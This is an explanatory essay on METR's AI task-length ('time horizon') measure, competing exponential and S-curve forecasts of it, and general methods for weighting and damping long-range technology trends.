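Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α measures the system's ability, and β measures how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the task length is 2^(α/β). If a system has a task length of two hours and its odds halve whenever t doubles, it succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

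METR calls this measure the "time horizon". It is based on how long tasks take people, though many assume it means how long an AI system can work alone. The systems usually finish several times faster than people do. A task length of two hours means a 50% chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. GPT-5 had a task length of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

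The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knows a company's code would often be quicker, so an eight-hour task in METR's tests may take an experienced employee much less than a day.

### A trend that sped up

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. GPT-4 had a task length of about five minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025. METR predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month. If task length doubled every seven months for five years, it would double 8.6 times and grow from one hour to about 380 hours, which is more than two months of full-time work.

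In January 2026, METR revised its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*, which expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in three years at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 330-fold |
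| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 5,300-fold |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years, so the trend probably did change around 2023 or 2024. But the choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later one made the trend steeper, although the AI systems were the same.

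The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now do tasks that take a person about a work week. Task length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

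The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a program can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics.

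### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

Most errors in measuring how long tasks take humans would change the estimated task lengths without changing the doubling time much. If every measured time were double its true value, every task length would be doubled too, and the line on the logarithmic scale would move up without getting steeper.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, that would move a forecast date by about five months.

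METR may have given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If so, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others, and the growth in AI task length would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found little difference between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models progressed from two-minute to 30-minute tasks between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, so this effect can't explain the growth since early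 2025. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that task length has grown exponentially.

### The S-curve with a midpoint in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau was about as plausible as further exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the task lengths of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so on this account growth had already stopped accelerating. The logistic curve's typical error was about 5 minutes (mean squared error 27), compared with about 18 minutes (mean squared error 340) for METR's exponential.

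However, they fitted their curve to the task lengths themselves, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of those lengths. The example below shows how much this matters.

| | Measured | Fitted | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early model | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 | 0.48 |
| The newest model | 173 minutes | 200 minutes | 729 | 0.02 |

The fit is wrong by a factor of two for the early model and by only 16% for the newest. The newest model's error counts 29 times as much as the early model's when errors are measured in minutes, but the early model's counts about 23 times as much when they are measured in logarithms. A curve fitted in minutes can therefore miss the early models badly and still have a low total error, as long as it passes close to the last few.

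Those last few models were OpenAI's o3 (94 minutes), xAI's Grok 4 (109 minutes), and OpenAI's GPT-5 (138 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes). Task length rose by 44 minutes in the 113 days from o3 to GPT-5, and by 35 minutes in the next 104 days. The growth in minutes per day slowed slightly, which a logistic curve can match only if its midpoint is nearby. But the margin of error for the newest model ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so the slowdown could easily have been noise.

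The best models had task lengths of about 100 minutes in June 2025, so the fitted ceiling, which is twice the level at the midpoint, must have been around 200 minutes. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's task length at 289 minutes in December, almost seven weeks before the paper, but the 15 models did not include it.

METR says it did not fit a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown and because early data leave the curve's ceiling very uncertain, as they do for other trends.

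### Multiplied S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why growth could look exponential and then stop. They divided AI ability into two parts. One is the base model, which learns from large amounts of text. The other is reasoning, in which developers train the model to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The paper multiplies the two parts:

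task length = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is the quality of the base model and R is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. When we multiply two quantities, their percentage growth rates add, so fast progress in reasoning can make up for slow progress in base models.

The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then leveled off. Its mean squared error was 204, which was lower than that of METR's exponential but much higher than that of the single S-curve.

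Ge and colleagues prove that the product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve flattens, and levels off after the last midpoint. This is close to Kurzweil's picture of successive technologies, except that new technologies stop arriving. They acknowledge that they built this assumption into the model and leave the question of future breakthroughs to others.

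Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the paper, and METR put its task length at about 12 hours. That was more than three times the ceiling of the single S-curve and well above METR's original exponential, which the multiplied curves were supposed to follow until July. The table compares what several methods implied for November 2026 with the reported result. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then.

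| Method | Implied task length, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | About 3 hours |
| Seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 8 hours |
| 131-day doubling from Claude Opus 4.5 | About 37 hours |
| 89-day doubling from Claude Opus 4.5 | About 93 hours |
| **Reported** | **About 40 hours** |

METR's original trend was therefore too low by a factor of about five after 21 months, and the S-curve by a factor of about 12. The rate since 2023 forecast one year very accurately, but a forecaster in January 2026 could not have known which of the three rates to use.

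Ge and colleagues had said that they considered continued exponential growth plausible and mainly wanted to show how fragile such forecasts were. They were right that the data could not rule out a plateau, but the data also could not support the paper's most striking result, a midpoint in June 2025.

### Alexander's 22%

Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in May 2026. He ranked the paper first in a mock hall of fame for premature predictions that a trend would level off in an S-curve, ahead of the projections for solar power and birth rates.

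He then considered how long the trend might last if we knew nothing about its causes. People usually date the rapid scaling-up of AI from 2019, so in 2026 it was seven years old. Lindy's law, which is Gott's rule from earlier, gives it a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of lasting at least two more years, so he put the chance that it would end within two years at 22%.

Under the law as Alexander describes it, a trend will last, on average, as long again as it already has. But his 22% chance of the trend ending within two years comes from the version in which seven years is the median. If seven years is the average, the chance is 40%, and in Taleb's version it is 12%.

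The start date also matters, and Alexander suggests measuring from the last time the trend changed shape. If growth sped up at the beginning of 2024, the current trend was only about two and a half years old when he wrote, and its chance of ending within two years was about 45%. Growth could then simply return to the earlier, slower rate.

Forecasters know more about AI than how long it has existed. Alexander notes that people who study data centers and their costs think companies can keep scaling up AI at the current pace for a few more years. Other factors, such as whether researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, are much harder to predict.

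### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest task length that METR would measure by the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the best model's task length was then about five hours, and that the trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a range from 15 hours (her 20th percentile) to 40 (her 80th).

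By 5 March she thought the forecast was much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with ten months left in the year. Of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that AI systems would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if researchers could still measure task lengths that long.

Her first forecast seems to have been too low, but the second may be too high. If the best models were at about 40 hours in November, task length would have to more than double by the end of December to pass 100 hours.

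The estimate that changed Cotra's mind was also very uncertain, with a margin of error for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, was at about 5.3 hours, so the data were compatible with anything from no growth to a doubling every three weeks. Cotra knew this and gave more weight to the number of long tasks Opus 4.6 had solved.

### What happens on real work

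Tests with automatic scoring leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated task lengths with data OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI. He uses the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, and estimates METR's figure for newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score.

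| Extrapolated task length at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| METR's measure, for the same models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| METR's measure, for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress | 111 times | 114 times |

The extrapolation for September was 26.7 hours, so the lengths on real work were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

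Naam responds to three objections. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate METR's measure. This seems a serious problem for the exact ratios, because the September figure is above the 16 hours at which METR's own measurements became unreliable. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. This is hard to check because, as Naam complains, Anthropic has not published comparable data.

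The third is that some real tasks may be impossible. If more than 20% of the requests people make can't be completed as written, no system can reach 80% success at any task length. METR looks for and removes faulty tasks, so its tests contain few impossible ones. The 80% measure could therefore greatly exaggerate the gap.

The gap is smaller in OpenAI's own figures at around 50% success. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours. This suggests a task length of two or three hours at 50% success, about one-fifteenth of the work week in METR's tests.

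Success also varied widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. An average task length combines abilities as different as these. METR expects task lengths across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

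A constant gap between tests and real work would do little to weaken the trend. If the tasks AI could do at work were 33 times shorter than those it could do in tests, and both lengths doubled every four months, real work would lag by about 20 months. A widening gap would weaken the trend much more, and Naam finds one. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% length grew far more slowly than in the extrapolations. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish a growth rate, but they are evidence against assuming that progress in tests carries over fully to real work.

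### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Forecasters also use task length to estimate when AI will take over AI research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that were several days long. It added that research as a whole would probably not speed up in proportion to its measures of agent use, because other bottlenecks remain.

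METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, using the company's internal information. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated AI progress there to be about twice as fast as the historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times.

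They responded by making their forecasts earlier. All of them now think AI systems able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even the one who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

That is a large change to base on one uncertain estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the main reasons for the estimate. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

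Doubling the pace would shorten a seven-month doubling time to three and a half months, close to the 3.6 months reported in November. But task length had already started growing faster by 2024, when the best models could do less than an hour of work, so AI doing AI research can't fully explain the speed-up. Whether such a speed-up continues depends on the returns to research, which are still disputed.

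### From a work week to a working life

Even two years ahead, the assumed growth rate makes a large difference. If task length starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 430 hours in November 2028, or two and a half months of full-time work. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work.

A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in a lifetime. Going from 12 hours to 80,000 takes 12.7 doublings:

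log₂(80,000 / 12) = 12.7

| Starting point | Doubling time | Reaches 80,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 4 months | Spring 2030 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 7 months | Mid-2033 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | Early 2030 |

The measure will probably stop working long before then. METR would have to pay for ten years of work to time four people on each of 30 month-long tasks. It would have to wait 40 years for the human results on tasks that take a whole career.

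It is also unclear what a very long task would be. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems are not a thousand-hour task. Cotra points out that longer projects tend to be easier to divide. Fixing a small bug is a job for one person, but a team can share a month's work, and almost nobody does a multi-year project as a single task. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could divide up a large project and others could do the pieces. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project precisely enough might take two months.

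The trend could therefore end by shooting upward instead of flattening. If an AI system did as well as human experts on tasks of every length, there might be no length at which its success rate fell to 50%. Its measured task length would then be infinite, even if it was no better than the experts.

With a four-month doubling time, task length would rise from 12 hours to about seven trillion hours in 13 years, roughly the total that all the world's workers work in a year. After a 75-year lifetime, or 225 doublings, it would reach about 10^69 hours, which does not correspond to any task a person could be timed on.

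## How much weight should a forecaster give a trend?

A steady exponential trend is good evidence about the next few years but weak evidence about the end of a lifetime, so its weight should depend mainly on the forecast horizon. Suppose a measure has doubled every two years for 60 years. Extrapolating that trend for another 75 years gives 37.5 more doublings, or about 200 billion-fold growth. A useful forecast would also give the probability that growth falls far short of that.

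### An order of work

Forecasters have no generally accepted best method. Tsai and colleagues note that the choice depends on the field, the data and experts available, and what the users need. These steps should suit most technology trends:

1. Fix the measure. Write down what will count, in units that will still mean something at the end of the forecast.
2. Test the trend with hindcasts. Use the longest record that is still relevant. J. Scott Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, cite a study of fertility in which five years of data led to a forecast of rising birth rates and 30 years of data led to a forecast of falling ones. A 60-year record is long enough to test 20-year forecasts, but not 75-year ones.
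3. List what drives the trend and what each driver costs to continue. Chip research has had to grow by about 7% a year, which an industry may be able to afford for a decade but hardly for a lifetime.
4. Look for limits within the forecast horizon. Check whether a physical limit applies to every possible design or only to the present one. If a ceiling comes only from fitting an S-curve before its midpoint, treat it as a lower bound, as Sandberg and colleagues suggest.
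5. Choose several reference classes, preferably before looking up how the cases turned out. Armstrong, Green and Graefe recommend asking between five and 20 experts to list similar past cases independently and rate how similar each one is.
6. State a distribution of outcomes and the observations that would change it. If different reference classes lead to different distributions, average them. Petropoulos and colleagues report that the best entries in a large forecasting competition, M4, combined several methods.

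Forecasting each factor behind a trend separately can help a lot when the factors have opposite effects. For example, road deaths equal the distance people drive multiplied by the deaths per mile. The distance tends to rise and the death rate tends to fall, so total deaths could rise or fall. Armstrong, Green and Graefe describe a test on 12 yearly series, including accidents and computer sales. For the nine that seemed suited to the method in advance, forecasting the factors separately reduced errors by 64%.

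The evidence for asking experts about similar cases is thinner. A study tested the method on eight conflicts, such as takeover battles and labor disputes, but not on technology forecasts. The method reduced errors by 25% compared with guessing, and by 39% when experts could think of at least two similar cases.

### How the weights shift with the horizon

The table applies Gott's rule to the 60-year-old trend and compares two sources of error. The standard errors come from the random-walk formula, with yearly shocks as large as those in transistor prices.

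| Forecast horizon | Growth if the trend continues | Chance that it lasts | One standard error from ordinary shocks | Error if growth stops halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.7-fold | 92% | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 2.4 |
| 20 years | 1,000-fold | 75% | Factor of 3.5 | Factor of 32 |
| 75 years | 200 billion-fold | 44% | Factor of 23 | Factor of 440,000 |

Over five years, a forecaster should assume by default that the trend will continue. Growth is unlikely to stop in that time, and even if it stopped halfway through, the forecast would be only slightly further off than ordinary shocks could make it. Anyone who predicts a slowdown this soon should be able to name a cause, such as a canceled factory or a material that is running out.

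In a 20-year forecast, inputs and limits deserve more weight than the past rate. Forecasters can often estimate them, because they know roughly how long a factory takes to build and how many researchers a country trains. Armstrong, Green and Graefe report a test on 20 annual business and economic series in which the known causes worked against the recorded trend. Ignoring the trend reduced the typical error by 18% for forecasts one year ahead and by 40% for those six years ahead, so knowing the causes helped more as the forecasts reached further ahead, even within six years.

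Over 75 years, the chance of a structural break matters most. The trend is more likely than not to end in that time, and if it stopped halfway through, the forecast error would be about 20,000 times larger than one standard error from ordinary shocks.

### Damped trends

Business forecasters have a standard way to give a trend less weight further ahead. They estimate the current level of a series and its current trend, then shrink the trend by a constant factor, φ, in each future period. The forecast for h periods ahead is:

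level + (φ + φ² + ... + φ^h) × trend

Forecasters can damp a trend by multiplying it by a factor, φ, each period. If φ is 1, the trend continues unchanged. If φ is 0.9, the first period adds 90% of the current trend, the second adds 81%, and all future periods together add only nine times the current trend.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested trend damping on 1,001 series from the first of the M competitions, in which researchers use hindcasts to compare forecasting methods. Most of the series were company sales, industry sales or economic statistics. One period ahead, damping reduced the average error only from 8.7% to 8.3%. Eighteen periods ahead, the longest horizon tested, it reduced the error from 24.8% to 21.7%.

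Later evidence mostly supports damping. In the eight relevant papers that Armstrong, Green and Graefe reviewed, damping reduced errors by an average of 12%, and it helped in all but one. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2011) fitted the damped trend method to 3,003 series from the third M competition. The best fit damped the trend in 84% or 70% of the series, depending on how they set the starting values.

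These results apply only partly to technology. The 18-period forecasts covered 18 months, and the longest forecasts for yearly data covered six years. Most business series also have weaker trends than transistor counts did. In a subset of 20 yearly series, most of which had strong trends, the fitted method damped the trend in only about a fifth and was no more accurate than a straight line. Another method in the competition damped every trend, and its long forecasts for strongly trending series were far too low. Farmer and Lafond's records of actual technologies are a closer test, and in those records progress fell only slightly short of forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

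Technology forecasters would also apply the damping to the logarithm of the measure, which makes long forecasts extremely sensitive to φ. For the trend that doubles every two years, the results are:

| φ per year | Growth in 5 years | Growth in 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7-fold | 200 billion-fold |
| 0.99 | 5.4-fold | 77 million-fold |
| 0.98 | 5.1-fold | 570,000-fold |
| 0.9 | 3.6-fold | 23-fold |

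The record can't show which of the middle rows is right. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, explains that φ can also be read as the probability that a trend survives each period without a sudden change. A trend has a 55% chance of going 60 years without such a change if φ is 0.99, and a 30% chance if φ is 0.98. An unbroken 60-year record therefore favors 0.99 by less than two to one, yet the two 75-year forecasts differ by a factor of more than 130.

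Forecasters disagree about when to damp a trend. Armstrong, Green and Graefe recommend it when the forecast horizon is longer than the record, as it is here. Gardner thinks this is too cautious. He forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, and mergers and policy changes often leave him with little relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth. He prefers to let the data determine φ. That works well over short horizons, but the example above shows why it isn't enough for a 75-year forecast.

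Armstrong, Green and Graefe also make an exception for Moore's law, writing that it would not be conservative to forecast a slowdown without strong evidence that the causes of the trend had changed. This is good advice for forecasts a few years ahead, but transistor costs were already falling more slowly by 2012. Over a lifetime, the exception would also conflict with their own rule about long horizons.

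Gardner quotes Steven Schnaars, whose book *Megamistakes* (1989) reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Schnaars found that forecasts of accelerating growth had led to the largest errors, and he advised readers to reduce any trend estimate they were given.

### Exponential growth bias

People who forecast by intuition tend to greatly underestimate where exponential growth leads, even when they know it will continue. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias.

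In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found that people continued an exponential series roughly as if its exponent were less than a fifth of the true value. For example, the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows about 2.7-fold at each step. Someone who uses a fifth of the exponent multiplies by only about 1.2 each time, and so expects about 400 after five more steps, when the true value is about 22,000.

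Seeing more data points did not help people extrapolate exponential growth in an experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. They showed 128 psychology students the same growth as three, five or seven numbers and gave them 20 seconds to estimate where it would lead if nothing held it back. For growth from 3 to 148, the correct answer was about 8,100. Wagenaar and Timmers's model of the answers implies typical estimates of about 780 from three numbers, 440 from five and 320 from seven. The steps between numbers are smaller when there are more of them, which may make the growth look less dramatic.

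*Intuition and Exponential Growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) lists studies that found the same bias in judgments about plant growth, pollution, the economy and personal finance. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports that people saw the spread of the coronavirus as linear, and that correcting this made them more willing to support social distancing.

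Knowing about the bias isn't enough to avoid it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment in which 83% to 91% of people expected others to underestimate the number of cases, but they still underestimated it themselves. They did better when the researchers described growth by its doubling time instead of a daily percentage. Wagenaar and Timmers add that people judge a series more accurately from a table than from a graph, and more accurately when it falls than when it rises. So a forecaster might give readers a table of the price per transistor rather than a graph of transistors per dollar.

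Some of this caution may be sensible. Harvey and Reimers (2013) found in *Trend Damping* that people underestimate steep trends but overestimate shallow or slowing ones. They suggest people expect the growth rates they usually see in life, where fast growth tends to slow down.

It is better to calculate the growth exactly, then apply any doubts to how long it will last. The bias toward low estimates is no substitute for damping the trend. Wagenaar and Timmers told the students to assume that nothing would hold the growth back, so the low answers were errors of calculation, not doubts about the trend. Someone who used a fifth of the exponent would turn 37.5 doublings into 7.5 and expect about 180-fold growth in 75 years, but that reduction has nothing to do with when the trend could end.

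### A distribution for 75 years

A forecaster can build a first distribution by assuming that the measure keeps doubling every two years until growth stops abruptly and never restarts. If the stopping date follows Gott's rule, the chance that a 60-year-old trend lasts at least h more years is 60/(60 + h).

The 25th percentile is the outcome with a 25% chance of something lower. To find it, set the chance of lasting longer to 75%:

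60/(60 + h) = 0.75, so h = 20 years

Twenty years allow ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold growth. Repeating this calculation for other percentiles gives the first column of results below. The other two columns add a physical limit and a possible successor.

| | Gott's rule alone | Limit in 20 years, no successor | Limit in 20 years, 50% chance of a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
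| 25th percentile | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Median | 1 billion-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 75th percentile | 200 billion-fold | 1,000-fold | 1 billion-fold |
| 90th percentile | 200 billion-fold | 1,000-fold | 200 billion-fold |
| Chance that growth lasts all 75 years | 44% | None | 22% |

With Gott's rule alone, plain extrapolation is the most likely single outcome but also the highest possible. No single number summarizes the rest well. The average growth is about 90 billion-fold, because the largest outcomes dominate it. The average number of doublings is about 24, or only 20 million-fold growth.

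The median also depends heavily on the rule. It would be about 5,500-fold or 200 billion-fold, rather than a billionfold, under the other two versions of Lindy's law that Ord describes. The assumption that growth stops completely affects the low percentiles more than the median. If the doubling time instead rises from two years to eight, the 10th percentile increases from tenfold to about 3,800-fold, while the median increases from a billionfold to four billion-fold. The distribution also leaves out the possibility that growth speeds up. A forecaster who gives a lasting acceleration a 10% chance would have to put some outcomes above 200 billion-fold.

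Now suppose engineers calculate that the present technology can improve only another 1,000-fold, which would take 20 years at the current pace. Under Gott's rule, the trend has a 75% chance of lasting that long. If no successor technology takes over, the forecast is therefore 1,000-fold at every percentile from the 25th upward. If growth followed an S-curve, it would slow earlier and take longer to approach the limit, but the final level would be about the same.

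For the last column, assume a 50% chance that another technology is ready in year 20 and continues the trend at the same pace. If it is, treat the overall trend as 80 years old, which gives it a 59% chance of lasting the other 55 years. The chance of growth throughout the 75 years is:

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.22

This is probably generous, because the successor may arrive late or soon reach its own limit. A ten-year delay would remove five doublings and reduce the highest outcome from 200 billion-fold to about six billion-fold.

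The median stays at 1,000-fold unless the chance of a successor is above two-thirds. At 80%, the median rises to about 260,000-fold. So once engineers have identified the limit, a forecaster would learn more by studying candidate successors than by fitting another curve to the old data.

### Planning for both a fast and a stalled course

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a forecast should help people make better decisions, and that the exact final level rarely affects those decisions. Few plans would change if growth were 200 billion-fold instead of one billion-fold. It is usually more useful to estimate the chance of passing a level at which people would act differently.

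| Improvement needed | Gott's rule alone | With the limit and a 50% chance of a successor |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 82% | 82% |
| 1 million-fold | 60% | 30% |

Someone whose plans depend on a 100-fold improvement can largely ignore the dispute about the limit, but someone who needs a millionfold improvement should prepare for both rapid growth and a stall. A government that expects computing to need far more electricity could reserve sites and grid connections now, but build the power stations in stages. People in their thirties could learn to use the new technology and still save for an ordinary retirement. Preparing for both outcomes takes more money or effort than planning for one, but it is worthwhile when a wrong guess would be expensive or hard to reverse.

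Regular reviews let people put off some decisions until they know more. Five more years of growth on trend would be only weak evidence about the long run. Under Gott's rule, they would raise the trend's chance of lasting to year 75 from 44% to 48%. A complete stop would be much stronger evidence. After five years, the measure would be about three standard errors below the forecast, a gap that ordinary shocks would be unlikely to explain. A slowdown to a four-year doubling time would be harder to detect, because the measure would take about ten years to fall two standard errors below the forecast.

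A review every five years therefore seems reasonable for this trend, with an extra one whenever its drivers or limits change significantly. The forecaster should decide in advance which changes would count as significant. For example, suppose a working prototype of the successor would exist by year 10 in 90% of cases where the successor will be ready on time, and in 30% of cases where it won't. Suppose also that the old trend is still going in year 10. If a prototype exists by then, the chance that the successor will be ready on time rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of growth through year 75 becomes 39%. If there is no prototype, those chances become 12.5% and about 6%.
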